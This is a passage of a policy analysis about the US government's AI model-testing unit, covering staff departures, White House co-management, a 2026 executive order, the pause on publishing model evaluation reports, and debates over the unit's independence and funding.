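Tabassi worked for both organizations. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its main voluntary guide to managing the dangers of AI. On January 30, Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, announced that she would run its AI program. It described her as NIST's chief AI adviser and did not mention the institute. She may have given up the institute post by then, or Brookings may have listed only the better-known job.

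The only reason she gave publicly for leaving was the appeal of her new position, where she looked forward to combining technical expertise with longer-term thinking about policy. Her departure became public three weeks before the reported plan to fire much of NIST's newer staff, so that plan can't have caused it, though the change of president might have.

Reich's departure looks routine. Axios (2024) reported that Reich was joining on public service leave from Stanford University. In a later talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich said the appointment had lasted for the past year.

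Christiano, the institute's best-known technical hire, apparently stayed. In July 2026, Transformer identified him as the center's head of AI safety and counted him among the strongest technical people in Washington. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, says he designs and runs tests of advanced models for capabilities that matter to national security, but it still uses the institute's original name, so it isn't good evidence of his current job.

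It is hard to tell from the known departures whether the unit lost its testing skills. Kelly came from the White House, Reich was on loan from a university, and Tabassi had a long career in standards. Christiano, who was in charge of the technical work, was still there 17 months after Kelly left. ABC News reported further departures in November 2026 but gave no names or number, so it is unclear whether he was among them.

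### Co-managers and a new executive order

The White House began helping to run the center around the time it removed Burns. In October 2026, Reuters cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, in which a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy.

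If the date is right, Fall had at least four superiors for nearly all of a three-month tenure: NIST's director, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. The arrangement seems to have had no published terms, so it isn't clear which of them could overrule the others.

In May, the Commerce Department took down the details of the center's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since Quartz still listed all three companies in July among those whose unreleased models the center tests.

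Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing the signing. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release, to help secure critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

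The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which the order put in charge of classified cyber testing, also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, whereas the center, under its own agreements, shares results confidentially with companies so that they can improve their safeguards.

According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, who was also a co-manager of the center.

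The case for involving CISA is weaker than the case for the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often criticizes the administration, describes CISA as "in tatters". The agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget, more than 60 times the AI unit's base funding for 2026.

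### What the unit stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo. The Journal's sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

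The pause had lasted almost six months by early December. The unit has largely stopped publishing reports on how particular models did in its tests, but it still publishes guidance on how to test models and respond when something goes wrong. Since the unit took its third name, NIST has posted its draft guide to measuring uplift and a set of key practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI systems. ABC News's statement that the unit "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

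The last such report in NIST's news list covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was tested in April. But the unit's web page also features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story, so even this part of the halt may have had an exception. Officials may have allowed reports on some Chinese models, or relaxed the pause later without announcing it.

The center had rarely published individual reports on American models, so the halt mostly deprives the public of reports on Chinese models. Secrecy is hardest to justify for those reports. A report on a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model could help an attacker or a foreign government. But anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker can already test it, while a business choosing software may be unable to find the model's security flaws without help.

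Senator Budd, who wanted the center to work with the NSA, made a similar argument. In a June 26 letter, he wrote that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped researchers and companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that foreign governments might steal American technology or poison the data that models learn from. He asked only that the administration let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

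Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. He sent copies to Lutnick and Bessent, as well as to the homeland security secretary, the White House chief of staff and the NSA's director, but to nobody at NIST.

Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to ABC News. The administration does not appear to have given them a date for resuming publication. The halt weakens the case for the fiscal 2027 request, because NIST had justified the extra money partly by the number of reports the center would publish.

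### The plan to move three officials

Trump created another center of authority in the autumn. After meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also became the administration's AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in the technology. That post had been vacant since David Sacks left in March.

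Eight days later, a report emerged that the administration planned to transfer three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and argued that the unit's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The officials' names are not public.

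It is unclear whether the transfer has happened. In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told ABC News that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a first step toward a transfer or a substitute for one. NIST's careers page still lists the unit as reporting to NIST's director, but the page was last updated before the plan became public.

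Losing three senior people would matter to a small unit. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee, the three would cost about $1.05 million a year, or nearly a tenth of the unit's base funding. If NIST kept paying them, it would be using its laboratory money to staff the White House. But NIST could hire replacements if the White House paid them and NIST were allowed to fill the posts. In either case, the remaining staff would have fewer managers available and an acting director with another job.

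### Independence and influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees will change or suppress the unit's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should be making policy on such powerful technology. ABC News compared the unit with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national safety standards. The AI unit cannot set binding rules and now says little publicly about individual models.

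No official is known to have altered one of the unit's findings, but there is fairly good evidence that officials have kept findings from the public, and the White House reportedly removed a director because of the director's former employer. The removal points to a danger that critics mention less often. A White House hostile to one company might welcome a harsh assessment of its models, just as one friendly to the industry might prefer a soft assessment. A company that expected unfair treatment could stop submitting its models.

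Better access to decision-makers would nonetheless address a weakness. In July, Transformer described the center as "sidelined", citing the government's decision that summer to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two related Anthropic models. The center seems to have tested the technology days before the controls took effect, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But the tests appear to have had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among Bessent, Sacks (by then a former official), the White House chief of staff, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

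The tests may have mattered more when the government reversed its decision. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two weeks, and Anthropic said that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the fact that a company under government pressure chose to cite the center's opinion suggests that the center had some influence. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, described the center as a key hub whose work the White House had elevated. Johnson and Transformer wrote in the same month, and both may be right, since the White House could want the test results while giving the people who produced them little part in the decision.

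Britain is the best example of closeness working. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the country's communications intelligence agency. The institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer found that it had more influence across government than the American center. It was also more visible. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the center. (The center may have found some too, since its agreements provide for sharing results confidentially.)

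The British comparison supports close ties to the head of government but not the publishing halt. The British institute has political connections and still gets public credit for its findings. It also has far more money and staff, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The other argument for closeness to the White House is that it could bring the center more money, but so far there is little evidence that it has. The administration wrote its request for a larger 2027 budget before Mythos came out, so the later White House involvement probably doesn't explain that request. The House committee cut the proposed increase in May, a month after Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. Kratsios did tell Congress in July that the center could use more resources, but he didn't name a sum.

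The White House can give the unit better access and perhaps some one-time money, but only Congress can provide a lasting increase in funding. Briefings on the unit's work, including classified ones, may satisfy some members of Congress. Others will have to decide whether to more than double the unit's budget when they can no longer read its main results.
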